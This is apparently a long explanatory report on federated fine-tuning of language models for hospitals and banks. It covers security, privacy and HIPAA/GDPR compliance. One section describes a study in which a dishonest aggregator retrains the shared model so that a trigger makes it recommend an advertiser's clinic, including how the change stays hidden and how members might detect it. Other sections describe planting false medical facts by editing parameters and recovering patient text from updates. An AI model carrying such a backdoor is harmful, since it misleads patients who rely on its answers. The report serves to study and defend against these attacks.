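A consortium of four would gain little from FedGraph. A single malicious member would have no accomplice to resemble, and two honest members could look suspiciously alike if they use the same record system. FedGraph also relies on most members being clean, so it does not address planted examples scattered among all of them.

### An aggregator that recommends a clinic

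All of these defences rely on an honest aggregator. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) study an aggregator that runs every round correctly and then retrains the finished model before handing it over. They imagine a cloud company that runs the server and colludes with an advertiser. When a patient asks the model to suggest a clinic, the model answers the medical question and also recommends the advertiser's clinic.

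The aggregator in this June 2026 study never saw the members' records, but it used what their updates revealed about the underlying text to make its retraining examples resemble the members' data. The main tests used four simulated members with public medical, mental-health and legal questions. On the medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B inserted the recommendation in 90% to 100% of the answers where the trigger was present. Across all four datasets and both models in these tests, the range was 75% to 100%.

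Other answers hardly changed. A language model scored them out of 10, and on the first medical dataset the average fell from 7.69 to 7.41 in one version of the attack and 7.04 in another. On the second, it stayed the same or rose slightly. The change stayed hidden because the aggregator's retraining data resembled members' data. When the aggregator retrained on generic medical questions instead, the average fell to 4.67 or 5.75, and members would probably have noticed.

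The attack still succeeded 84% to 92% of the time on medical and mental-health questions when users asked for a recommendation in their own words. It was weaker with smaller adapters, and at rank 512 its success rate with Llama fell to between 72% and 75%. Most of the tests used rank 1,024, so they provide little evidence about how well the attack would work on a system like Fed-MedLoRA, whose adapters have rank 16.

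Zhu, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest aggregator may have easier options, such as editing the model's parameters directly. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) showed in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that such edits can plant false medical facts. They changed 1.1% of a model's parameters and preserved its performance on other medical tasks. Protecting the updates would not stop this attack, because the aggregator would not need to learn anything from them.

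Privacy measures did little against the clinic attack. Under secure aggregation, it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in tests with four and six members, because the sum of the members' updates still revealed enough about their text. Zhu, Dai and colleagues also had members add a small amount of noise to their updates. The attack still worked at least 95% of the time, while the noise alone cut the quality of ordinary answers from 7.69 to 3.69. The researchers do not present this level of noise as real differential privacy. More noise made training unstable.

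### Testing the model that comes back

Members can check for tampering by comparing the final model with earlier ones. Zhu, Dai and colleagues measured how much the parameters changed between rounds. The aggregator's dishonest retraining made the last change 2.9 times the average on one dataset and 2.4 times on another, which would have alerted a member that had kept its old copies. However, they point out that the aggregator could limit the size of its change or disguise it with unusual updates in earlier rounds.

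The size check also conflicts with the defences in which the aggregator retrains the combined model on safety examples. A member using the check could not tell honest safety retraining from a planted advertisement, because both change the model in ways that averaging cannot explain. An aggregator that retrains the model should therefore give members the examples and settings it used, so that they can repeat the retraining.

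Testing the model's behaviour is more direct. A member could ask the returned model questions whose answers someone could profit from, such as which clinic, drug or lender it recommends, and look for names that keep coming up. If a trigger works 95% of the time, a single question containing it would probably expose it, but this is much harder if the trigger is a rare phrase that the tester has to guess. Zhu, Dai and colleagues did not try such a test.

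In one test, a member fine-tuned the returned model on its own clean data, with five examples per step. Attack success fell from 95% to 80% after 20 steps, 42% after 40 and 8% after 100. A hospital could easily find the 500 examples that 100 steps require. But the attack would still work about one time in 12, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Each hospital would also end up with a different model and have to test it separately.

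### Repeating the aggregator's arithmetic

FedAvg is simple enough that someone else can repeat the calculation. In the earlier example, anyone who has the four hospitals' values and weights can confirm that the shared value should be 0.180. If the aggregator returns 0.300, it has either made a mistake or cheated. Repeating the calculation catches an altered parameter without guessing the trigger, and it works equally well whether the aggregator altered the parameter by retraining or by direct editing.

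A laptop can average four Fed-MedLoRA adapters, because each has 42 million parameters and takes up about 170 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The parties would have to agree on how much difference to tolerate or use exact arithmetic, because computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results.

Confidentiality is the main obstacle to reproducible aggregation. Members who repeat the calculation themselves would see one another's updates, which competing banks are unlikely to accept. An independent auditor could repeat it instead, but would see the same updates as the aggregator. Zhu, Dai and colleagues suggest that cryptographic protocols that verify the sum could close this gap, and they mention ELSA, a secure aggregation protocol designed to withstand dishonest participants. They expect verification to take a lot of computing resources for models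 with billions of parameters, though adapters should reduce the load. They tested neither ELSA nor a repeated calculation, so the case for reproducible aggregation rests on arithmetic rather than a trial with a federated language model.

An average of model updates can be computed correctly and still contain a backdoor. Checking the calculation confirms that the aggregator combined the updates as promised, but not that the members' updates or the starting model were clean.

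### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, like the one in Swift's design for its fraud trial, can prove to members which program it is running. In a process called *attestation*, the processor measures the program and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Members compare the measurement with that of code they have reviewed, and send their updates only if the two match. If an aggregator added a retraining step, the measurement would change.

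FedGraph, the classifier in *Safe-FedLLM* and Fed-MedLoRA+ all need to examine individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. Attestation could also resolve this conflict, because a program inside an attested environment could examine each update without showing any of them to the people who run the server. Members would have to insist that the signed program also produces the final model file, since otherwise the operator could alter the model after it leaves that environment.

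There is little evidence here too. Swift's design shows that a financial network considered the hardware practical for an anomaly-detection model, but it was not a test against a dishonest operator. Zhu, Dai and colleagues did not include attested hardware among their defences. A weakness found in 2025 is particularly relevant to an aggregator that owns its machines. In *TEE.fail*, academic and industry researchers attached a device to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, including some used for attestation. With an attestation key, an operator could sign a false statement about the program it was running. The attack requires physical access, so members would be safer if the server were in a data centre that the aggregator does not control.

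## Patient and customer text recovered from the shared model

Text from members' records can leak in two ways, and each needs its own protection. The shared model can repeat memorised text in its answers, which hiding the updates does not prevent. Text may also leak through the updates during training, even if the model never repeats it.

### What one member can learn about the others' records

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, tested how much a curious member could extract from the shared model alone. Four members trained it for 60 rounds, using each example only once. The main results are for Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, trained on the Enron emails. Researchers often use these emails, about half a million messages from a collapsed energy company, as a substitute for private correspondence. Gemma and Qwen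 models leaked text too, as did models trained on Reddit comments and legal cases.

The researchers gave the model the first 80% of an email and compared its ending with the real one. In the last ten rounds, the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 2.0% of endings almost perfectly, and the smallest model reproduced 1.0%. The researchers also counted names, phone numbers, email addresses, dates and web links by hand. After 60 rounds, the 8-billion-parameter model had correctly recovered 44 of 118 details (37%), compared with 14 of 84 (17%) after three rounds. These percentages overstate the typical risk because they cover only the 30% of endings closest to the originals. Some of the published examples are form letters, such as automatic order confirmations, which are easier to reproduce than personal messages.

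An attacker could recover sensitive details without knowing part of an email in advance. When the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 30 texts without a prompt, four contained sensitive details that exactly matched a real email.

A member has an advantage over an ordinary user because it receives the model after every round and can see how the model's predictions change. Using those changes increased leakage by about 10% when the model wrote without a prompt. When the 8-billion-parameter model completed emails, Guo and colleagues report an increase of 13.4% in their results but 21.4% in their introduction. The aggregator cannot withhold the intermediate models because members need them for the next round.

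None of the four defences in the study solved the problem:

- LoRA adapters of rank 32 kept leakage low in the two smallest models, which also learned little from the data. Leakage still rose in the two larger ones.
- Noise added for differential privacy reduced leakage considerably, but the model fitted the data less well.
- A penalty for moving too far from the original model had the same benefit and the same drawback.
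- Starting from a safety-aligned version of Llama reduced leakage without stopping it.

Guo and colleagues measured the drawbacks by training loss rather than task accuracy, so it is hard to say how much a hospital or bank would notice them.

### Patient details in a model's answers

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured memorisation of real patient records, though not in a federated model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses. The share of correct first suggestions rose from 48.6% to 54.8%. In 10,000 responses, the model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifiable health information that US privacy law covers. These were 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names (some of them doctors') and 79 locations. The researchers checked each one against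 the original notes. Lucky guesses might explain some of the correct ages but few of the names.

The researchers deliberately left identifiers in the records. A hospital would normally remove them before training, but removal is imperfect. When the researchers read 200 responses themselves, they found 30 pieces of PHI that their detection tool had missed. They also found 98 other sensitive details, including alcohol abuse, a death in the family and specific treatments. *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, a paper on radiology reports, warns that device identifiers and drug names can survive de-identification and help identify a patient when combined with other data.

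Stopping training early would not have avoided the problem. In a medical version of the model, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

### Adapter size and copied notes

The closest test to a hospital federation had more encouraging results. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) simulated three members with different sets of medical questions and mixed real clinical notes into each set. They repeated 30% of the notes ten times. After training, they prompted the model with part of a note and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens.

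LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with training all the parameters, with almost no loss of accuracy. It also reduced memorisation of legal and financial text. Models trained in a federation usually memorised less than models trained on pooled data. However, Bossy and colleagues found some memorisation in every setting and do not regard LoRA as sufficient protection.

The next table shows how the result depends on the adapter's rank in a test with pooled data and Llama 3.2 3B. All figures are percentages.

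| Rank | Exact copies, notes not repeated | Exact copies, notes repeated ten times | Medical accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 50.9 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 51.2 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 21.05 | 51.1 |
| 128 | 0.42 | 37.35 | 51.0 |
| 256 | 0.57 | 48.95 | 54.2 |
| 1,024 | 0.63 | 49.81 | 53.0 |

The adapters in Fed-MedLoRA have rank 16, which is in the safer part of this table, but the rank-16 model reproduced 6.2% of the repeated passages when near copies were included. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025) also found that higher ranks increased memorisation of reports about drug side effects, though the increases got smaller as the rank grew.

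Repetition matters even more than rank here. Real records contain many repeats because clinicians often copy paragraphs from one day's note into the next, and banks send thousands of nearly identical letters. Removing duplicates before training would be an easy precaution that each member can take on its own.

### Text reconstructed from updates

An adapter's updates can reveal the text it was trained on, even though adapters contain few numbers. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied an aggregator that follows the rules but examines the updates it receives. The aggregator recovered nearly every word that a member had trained on, for three language models and batches of up to eight sentences. With Qwen2.5 7B, recovery was still perfect for a batch of 128. With GPT-2 Large, it fell to zero on two of the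 three datasets once a batch contained 64 sentences.

The sentences averaged 8 to 21 words, much shorter than a discharge summary, and the experiments used only the first two layers of each model. The paper's abstract refers to low-rank adapters, but the attack works on "bottleneck" adapters, which pass the model's signals through a narrower layer. Chen, Luo and colleagues say the attack would not apply directly to other methods, which would include LoRA. In the main tests, the narrow layer was still half as wide as the model. They show mathematically that the attack cannot recover more distinct tokens than that layer has units, so smaller adapters leak less to this attack.

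*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) attacked LoRA itself, using an aggregator that tampers with the model it sends to members. The aggregator recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from rank-4 adapters with three of the four models tested. Lowering the rank to 2 did not prevent this. When a batch held 64 texts, the aggregator still recovered 42% to 52% of the tokens.

A hospital is more likely to notice this attack than the phone users Sami and colleagues had in mind. The researchers did not try to keep the tampered model accurate, so a hospital that tested the model before training it on patient records would probably see that something was wrong. The hospital could also compare the file's checksum, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one the original developer published. The main tests also used BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than the models in the hospital and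 bank projects.

Both studies examined updates from a single batch. A member that trains for hundreds of steps before sending an update mixes much more text into it, which should make exact recovery harder. But *SOMP* (2026) reports that an aggregator that follows the rules can reconstruct text better than earlier methods allowed, with the largest gains for long texts and large batches.

### What differential privacy promises

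Differential privacy limits both kinds of leak. Its formal definition compares two collections of records, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. For example, someone might think there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training data before studying the finished model. The table shows how confident they can become afterward if δ is negligible.

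| ε | Largest change in probability (e^ε) | 50% belief can rise to at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |
| 25 | 72 billion times | almost 100% |

These are upper limits, and actual attackers may learn much less. A high ε therefore doesn't prove that a model leaks, but it gives a hospital very little assurance that the model is safe.

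The second parameter, δ (delta), allows a small probability that the limit fails. It must be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. For the 100,000 notes in the earlier four-hospital example, a δ of 0.00001 would formally permit a method that published one note on average.

A member usually achieves the guarantee by limiting how much each example can change the model in one training step and then adding random noise. Each step weakens the protection. *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026) proves that, in its own system, the ε values of successive rounds add up. At 0.5 per round, four rounds give a total of 2 and 60 rounds give 30. More careful accounting can produce a lower total.

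Noise protects members from the aggregator only if they add it before sending their updates. If the aggregator adds it afterwards, it protects them only from people who see the combined result. In the defence test by Chen, Luo and colleagues, the server that added the noise was also the attacker. The test is useful for judging how much noise would be needed, but a real attacking server would have seen the updates without noise first.

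### A record, a patient or an institution

A privacy guarantee of "ε = 1" is incomplete without the unit it protects. Record-level protection hides whether one note was in the training data. Patient-level protection hides all of a person's notes together, and institution-level protection hides everything a hospital or bank contributed.

The clinical notes that Bossy and colleagues used consist of 1,304 records from 296 patients, an average of 4.4 per patient. With a record-level ε of 1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most 2.7. For a patient with four records, the patient-level ε is 4 and that limit rises to 55. A bank customer with hundreds of messages would get almost no privacy guarantee from the same setting. Hospitals and banks should therefore ask for a limit per patient or customer, which requires them to link each person's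 records before training.

Protecting an institution is much harder in a small federation. If four equal members take part, each supplies a quarter of the average, and enough noise to hide one member's share would also hide much of what the model had learned.

Even a limit per patient can leave some information unprotected, because one person's notes may describe someone else, as when a daughter's record mentions her father's illness. Bossy and colleagues cite doubts about whether differential privacy suits ordinary language at all, since it is unclear where one person's information begins and ends.

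### The cost in accuracy

Published estimates of how much differential privacy reduces model performance vary widely. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) compared federated language models with and without differential privacy at ε = 25. On a test of reasoning about hypothetical situations, one model scored 40.90% without it and 25.00% with it, but the paper reports little effect on another reasoning test. An ε of 25 is a very weak privacy guarantee, so the model lost almost 16 points on the first test for little protection.

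Chen, Luo and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of twice the maximum update size reduced text recovery to below 2%. They conclude that effective noise makes a model unusable, because BERT's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 69.2%. But they measured the 69.2% with five times the noise that reduced recovery to below 2%, and they do not report accuracy at that lower noise level. Noise that stops the attack may therefore reduce accuracy less than they suggest.

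The same experiment casts doubt on the privacy variant of Fed-MedLoRA, whose stronger setting used noise of 0.01 times the maximum size. In the tests by Chen, Luo and colleagues, recovery stayed at about 100% with that proportion of noise. The comparison is rough because the two systems add noise to different things, but a standard calculation for this type of noise also gives an ε above 5,000 for a single round, which is far too high to assure patients of privacy.

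Part of the cost comes from LoRA itself, because multiplying its matrices B and A also multiplies the noise in them. If the noise is n_B and n_A, the product becomes

(B + n_B)(A + n_A) = BA + B·n_A + n_B·A + n_B·n_A

Training only one matrix at a time removes the last term. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2026) chooses which matrix to train for each layer in each round. Under strict privacy limits, its method scored up to 7.5 percentage points higher than other federated LoRA methods on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) compares the two approaches on an image-recognition test at ε = 1, where training both matrices gave 55.98% accuracy and training only one gave 61.94%. Better methods will probably further reduce the accuracy lost to privacy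 protection.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because differential privacy works by limiting what a model can learn from one person. If a single patient in the federation had a rare reaction to a drug, a model with strong patient-level protection should not learn about it. These tests also do not show how much accuracy a model would lose on clinical notes or customer messages under a strict limit on what it can learn from each person.

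### Adding updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's or bank's update, often by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel out when the aggregator adds up the updates. It does not stop the finished model from repeating patient or customer text from its training data.

Suppose three hospitals want to add up their changes to one parameter. Each pair secretly agrees on a mask, a number that one hospital adds to its change and the other subtracts. Hospitals A and B agree on 31, A and C on 12, and B and C on 45.

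| Hospital | True change | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5 | + 31 + 12 | 48 |
| B | −2 | − 31 + 45 | 12 |
| C | 4 | − 12 − 45 | −53 |
| Total | **7** | 0 | **7** |

The aggregator receives 48, 12 and −53, which add up to the correct total of 7. To use FedAvg, each hospital first multiplies its change by its number of training examples, and the aggregator divides the sum by the total number of examples.

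Real systems use whole numbers that restart from zero at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, which makes every masked number look random. The limit must be higher than any possible true total, since a system that restarts at 100 would record 107 as 7. *FORTA* (2025) notes that a higher limit avoids such errors but adds overhead. Protocols must also handle lost connections. If hospital C drops out after A and B have sent their numbers, the aggregator gets 60 instead of 3, the true sum for A and B, so the remaining hospitals have to help remove the leftover masks.

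Bossy and colleagues tried a protocol that uses two kinds of encryption to compute a simple sum and found that it added negligible computing time.

In a small federation, the sum can still reveal individual updates. Hospitals B and C could subtract their own updates from the total and learn A's exactly. If only two hospitals take part, each learns the other's update in every round. A dishonest aggregator can also bypass the protection. In *MineGrad*, such an aggregator recovered all of a target's 16-token text from the combined updates of 100 members, and about 80% of the tokens in a 32-token text. The attack requires the aggregator to send different models to different members, so members can detect it by comparing model checksums in each round.

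### Inspecting updates that nobody may see

The masks that keep honest members' updates private also hide malicious updates. The aggregator cannot determine whether hospital B's true change was −2 or 8,000, so it cannot use defences that compare or classify individual updates. *FORTA* describes this conflict between privacy and protection against malicious members as fundamental.

One way to have both is to compare the updates while they remain hidden. *FORTA* does this with a version of Krum. This takes a lot of computation because Krum needs the distance between every pair of updates. A Fed-MedLoRA adapter has 42 million parameters, and four members form six pairs, so each round takes about 250 million multiplications. Ten members form 45 pairs and need about 1.9 billion. Multiplying hidden numbers also takes much more computation than adding them, and a plain secure sum needs only addition.

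Another approach is to make each member prove that its hidden update meets a condition, such as a maximum size. *Armadillo* (2025) combines secure aggregation with such checks and adds only lightweight steps to the basic protocol. The checks would stop hospital B from sending 8,000, but they would not stop a member that trains normally on harmful answers.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also covers an aggregator that cheats. Its protocol checks, without revealing any update, that the aggregator measured the similarity of the updates correctly, excluded those that failed a set threshold and added up the rest. It uses simple calculations and comparisons to keep the proofs manageable. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) combines existing robust rules with a different way of encoding the updates.

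Hiding the updates during comparison does not make the rule more effective. Krum did little against members with harmful answers even when the aggregator could see every update. Hidden updates also make it harder to investigate why a rule wrongly excluded an honest hospital.

A federation that uses ordinary secure aggregation can still test the shared model after each round, since every member receives it. If the model starts giving dangerous answers, testing it won't show which member caused them. The members could add up the same updates again, leaving out one member each time, to see when the problem disappears. However, this would expose the individual updates that secure aggregation is meant to hide, because subtracting each new total from the original gives the missing member's update.

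## HIPAA and European data protection law

A hospital that sends an update to an aggregator may be disclosing patient information, because an attacker can reconstruct training text from some updates. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs such disclosures. Its Privacy Rule limits what hospitals, other healthcare providers and health insurers may do with protected health information (PHI), and its Security Rule requires them to safeguard electronic PHI. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes and enforces both rules.

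HIPAA covers a hospital's own use of PHI as well as its disclosure to others. Training a model on PHI counts as use, so the hospital needs a legal basis even if no record leaves the building. Suppose hospital A from the earlier example is American and wants to train on its 50,000 notes.

### Treatment, operations or research

Hospital A does not need patients' permission to use PHI for treatment, payment or what HIPAA calls health care operations. Treatment means caring for particular patients, including consultations about them. Using an assistant to read a patient's record and answer a doctor's question is part of treatment, but training a model on thousands of past patients' notes fits the definition poorly.

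Operations are a better fit. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, they include quality assessment and improvement, as long as generalizable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting study. HHS's guidance page *Research* defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

The same training run can therefore be operations or research, depending on the hospital's purpose. If hospital A wants a model that keeps its own medication lists accurate, it can argue that training is quality improvement. If the four hospitals mainly want to test whether federated training works and publish the results, they are doing research.

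For research with identifiable records, hospital A needs either each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without the PHI. Collecting signatures for 50,000 notes would be hard, so a waiver is the realistic choice. A careful board would ask what the updates and the finished model might reveal.

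HIPAA gives most protected health information (PHI) the same protection, however sensitive it is. The Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026) gives genetic information as an example. It lists psychotherapy notes as an exception because they require stricter written authorisation before disclosure, so Hospital A should leave them out of the training data.

### Removing identifiers from clinical notes

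If hospital A de-identifies its notes, they stop being PHI and the Privacy Rule no longer restricts their use. One method is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and all dates more specific than a year. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

This method suits tables better than prose. If a note records that a patient started a drug on 4 March and developed a rash on 7 March, removing both dates also removes the three-day interval, which may be the most useful fact in the note. The Yale study of memorised records found that software also misses identifiers.

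The other method is *expert determination*, in which an expert in statistical de-identification must find, and document, that the risk of identification is "very small". The test, reproduced in the Network for Public Health Law's *HIPAA Expert Determination De-Identification Method* (2019), covers identification by an "anticipated recipient" using the information alone or combined with other reasonably available information. An expert can let the hospital keep some dates if the risk remains very small. HHS has set no numerical threshold for "very small".

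### The minimum necessary

When hospital A uses PHI for operations, or for research under a waiver, it must make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum necessary for the purpose. The Fed-MedLoRA members trained on fewer than 100 documents each. If hospital A plans to use 50,000 notes for a similar task, it should be able to explain what the extra notes add. It could train on 100 notes, then 1,000, then 10,000, and stop when accuracy levels off.

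The same requirement limits which employees can use the notes. An engineer who fixes the training software may need to see error messages but not the whole record system.

HHS published a revised Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that hospitals then have 180 days to comply and that the rule cuts the time they have to answer patients' requests for their records from 30 days to 15.

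The revision probably matters little for federated training. Its proposed version added an exception to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard only for disclosures to health plans that coordinate an individual patient's care, according to a meeting summary from NCVHS (2026), the committee that advises HHS on health data.

### The contract with the aggregator

An outside company that handles PHI on a hospital's behalf is a *business associate* and must sign a contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the contract must state how the company may use the PHI, require safeguards, and require the company to return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if feasible. If hospital A's updates contain PHI, a company that runs the aggregator for the hospital's operations needs such a contract.

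Secure aggregation probably doesn't remove this duty. In its 2016 guidance on cloud computing, HHS treats a company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted PHI and has no key to decrypt it. An aggregator that receives masked updates is in a similar position.

The duty to return or destroy PHI is hard to apply to a trained model. The aggregator can delete its stored updates, but it cannot remove hospital A's influence from a model that has since been trained for many more rounds. Where destruction is infeasible, the contract must continue to protect the information and limit its further use. Before the first round, hospital A should therefore settle who may keep the model and whether the company may use it in its own products.

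A contract with the aggregator also doesn't cover the other members, who all receive the shared model. If that model contains PHI, each copy is a further disclosure. HIPAA generally permits a hospital to disclose PHI for another hospital's operations only for certain purposes, such as quality improvement, and only about patients both hospitals have served. Hospitals B, C and D will never have treated most of A's patients. A formal joint arrangement between the hospitals can relax this limit, and a research waiver avoids it.

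### The Security Rule and its delayed update

The Security Rule requires hospital A to carry out an accurate and thorough *risk analysis* of threats to its electronic PHI. Federated training can leave PHI in new places, such as prepared training files, saved models and error logs. Tahera and colleagues warn that identifiers removed from a finished dataset can survive in temporary exports and in the logs of the programs that cleaned it. The analysis has to cover those copies as well as the dataset.

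The rule's access controls restrict electronic PHI to people and programs with permission to use it. Each user needs a unique identity, and the hospital must have a way to record and examine activity on its systems. These controls help against an employee who copies a saved model, but only if the hospital has recognised that the model may contain PHI.

The current HIPAA rule makes encryption "addressable", which means a hospital must assess whether it is reasonable for them to use. If it is not, the hospital must document why and adopt an equivalent safeguard where that is reasonable.

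In January 2025, HHS proposed tightening the HIPAA Security Rule. The proposal would end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. It would also require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards". The EHR Association criticised this phrase in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) because the proposal does not name the standards. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*.

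The proposal has not become law. In July 2026, the government's regulatory agenda moved the expected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that such dates are only projections. A consortium that starts now cannot rely on the Security Rule to require every member to encrypt its updates, so it should put that requirement in its own agreement.

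### Whether an update or adapter is itself PHI

Under HIPAA, protected health information (PHI) is health information that identifies a patient or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. The definition doesn't mention model updates, but it also doesn't depend on format, so a list of parameters is not automatically exempt.

The attacks in the previous section are the main reason to treat updates as PHI. If someone can extract a patient's name and diagnosis from a file, it hardly matters that the file stores them as numbers. Tahera and colleagues note that even a partial leak may identify a patient with a rare disease in a small dataset. In the preamble to its January 2025 proposal, HHS wrote that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in AI training data and prediction models that a hospital maintains. That does not settle how to tell whether a particular model contains PHI.

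However, much of the information that hospitals derive from patients is not PHI. Hospital A can publish the average age of its 50,000 patients without identifying anyone, and an update that combines hundreds of training steps may reveal just as little about each person. Most successful attacks on updates used a single batch of short texts. Treating every adapter as PHI would also be burdensome. If hospital A lost a copy, it might have to notify every patient whose notes went into it, unless it could show a low probability that the information had been compromised.

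HHS guidance on de-identification allows an expert to find that a code derived from protected health information (PHI), such as a scrambled record number, is de-identified. By analogy, a model update derived from patient records does not have to remain PHI, but someone must check whether it could still identify patients.

Expert determination seems the best way to decide whether hospital A's updates and the shared adapter are PHI. An expert could run extraction attacks on the hospital's own updates and measure how much text they recover. A finding about an aggregator that sees only sums of updates would not cover one that sees every update, and neither finding would cover an adapter published on the internet. The finding would also become less reliable as attacks improve. Differential privacy would strengthen the case for de-identification, though no value of ε automatically satisfies HIPAA.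 Until an expert finds otherwise, hospital A would be prudent to handle both its updates and the shared adapter as PHI.

### Is federated training the only legal route?

Tahera and colleagues write that pooling raw data across institutions violates HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as well as hospitals' own policies and agreements. They call federated fine-tuning "the only legally and operationally viable mechanism" for adapting language models to clinical data. As a statement about HIPAA, this is wrong. HIPAA gives hospitals several ways to share records:

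| Route | What can leave the hospital | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| De-identification | Notes that no longer count as PHI | Expert determination or removal of 18 identifiers |
| Limited data set | Notes with dates, towns and postcodes, but without names and other direct identifiers | Data use agreement, for research, public health or operations |
| Waiver | Identifiable notes for research | Approval from an ethics or privacy board |
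| Authorisation | Identifiable notes | Each patient's signature |
| Data aggregation | Identifiable notes from several hospitals, combined by their business associate | Analysis for the hospitals' own operations |

The limited data set is particularly useful for clinical notes because it preserves the order of events. Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the rule, which also lets a business associate prepare the data, but someone still has to find every name in the text. It is debatable whether training a language model counts as the kind of analysis the rule allows under data aggregation.

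Researchers already pool data. Li and colleagues, for example, trained a comparison model on pooled data in the Fed-MedLoRA study. Tahera and colleagues observe that most studies of language models in healthcare use de-identified collections such as MIMIC. GDPR allows research on health data with patients' explicit consent or under national laws that provide suitable safeguards, so it doesn't ban pooling outright.

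Their claim is more convincing as a description of what hospitals are willing to do. A hospital's lawyers may refuse to release notes that HIPAA would let it share, because one missed name could cause a breach. Federated training may then be the only option that every member accepts, but each hospital still needs a legal basis for using its own records and for sharing any PHI in its updates.

### When a model is anonymous in Europe

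GDPR applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, so notes that are no longer PHI for a hospital in Boston could still be personal data for an aggregator in Berlin.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), the EU briefing cited earlier, warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. The Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions, so the paper is non-binding advice for hospitals.

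The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that hospitals answer to, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from its parameters and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

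The Supervisor warns about what the aggregator can learn during training, while the Board's test covers what members and users can learn from the trained model. A model that reproduces patients' names, as the one trained on Yale's records did, would surely fail the Board's test.

The Board's test is probably harder to pass than HIPAA's. Under HIPAA, an expert considers anticipated recipients, but the Board also wants authorities to consider people who access the model without permission. For evidence, the Board suggests records of how the developer selected and cleaned the data, and tests against extraction and reconstruction attacks.

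If the shared model is not anonymous, every hospital that holds a copy has duties under GDPR, including duties to the other hospitals' patients. The European Data Protection Board also expects an organisation that uses someone else's model to make an appropriate check of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully. Each member of a federation should therefore ask the others for their legal basis for training.

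### Governance tools for academic medical centres

Hospitals also need a procedure for deciding which projects to approve. Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues at Oregon Health & Science University and NVIDIA offer one for academic medical centres in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (February 2026). They illustrate it with NVIDIA's own software, FLARE, which the NCI used in the first year of its federated network.

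A hospital first rates the data and the model as high or low risk. PHI, genomic data and rare conditions make the data high risk. A language model is high risk because of its complexity, as is any model that directly affects patient care. The ratings determine the review:

| Data risk | Model risk | What reviewers check about the model | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, limited access, encrypted updates and/or differential privacy |
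| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetted administrators, limited access |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, resistance to attack | Limited access, extra scrutiny of project leads and administrators |
| Low | Low | Expedited review | Limited access |

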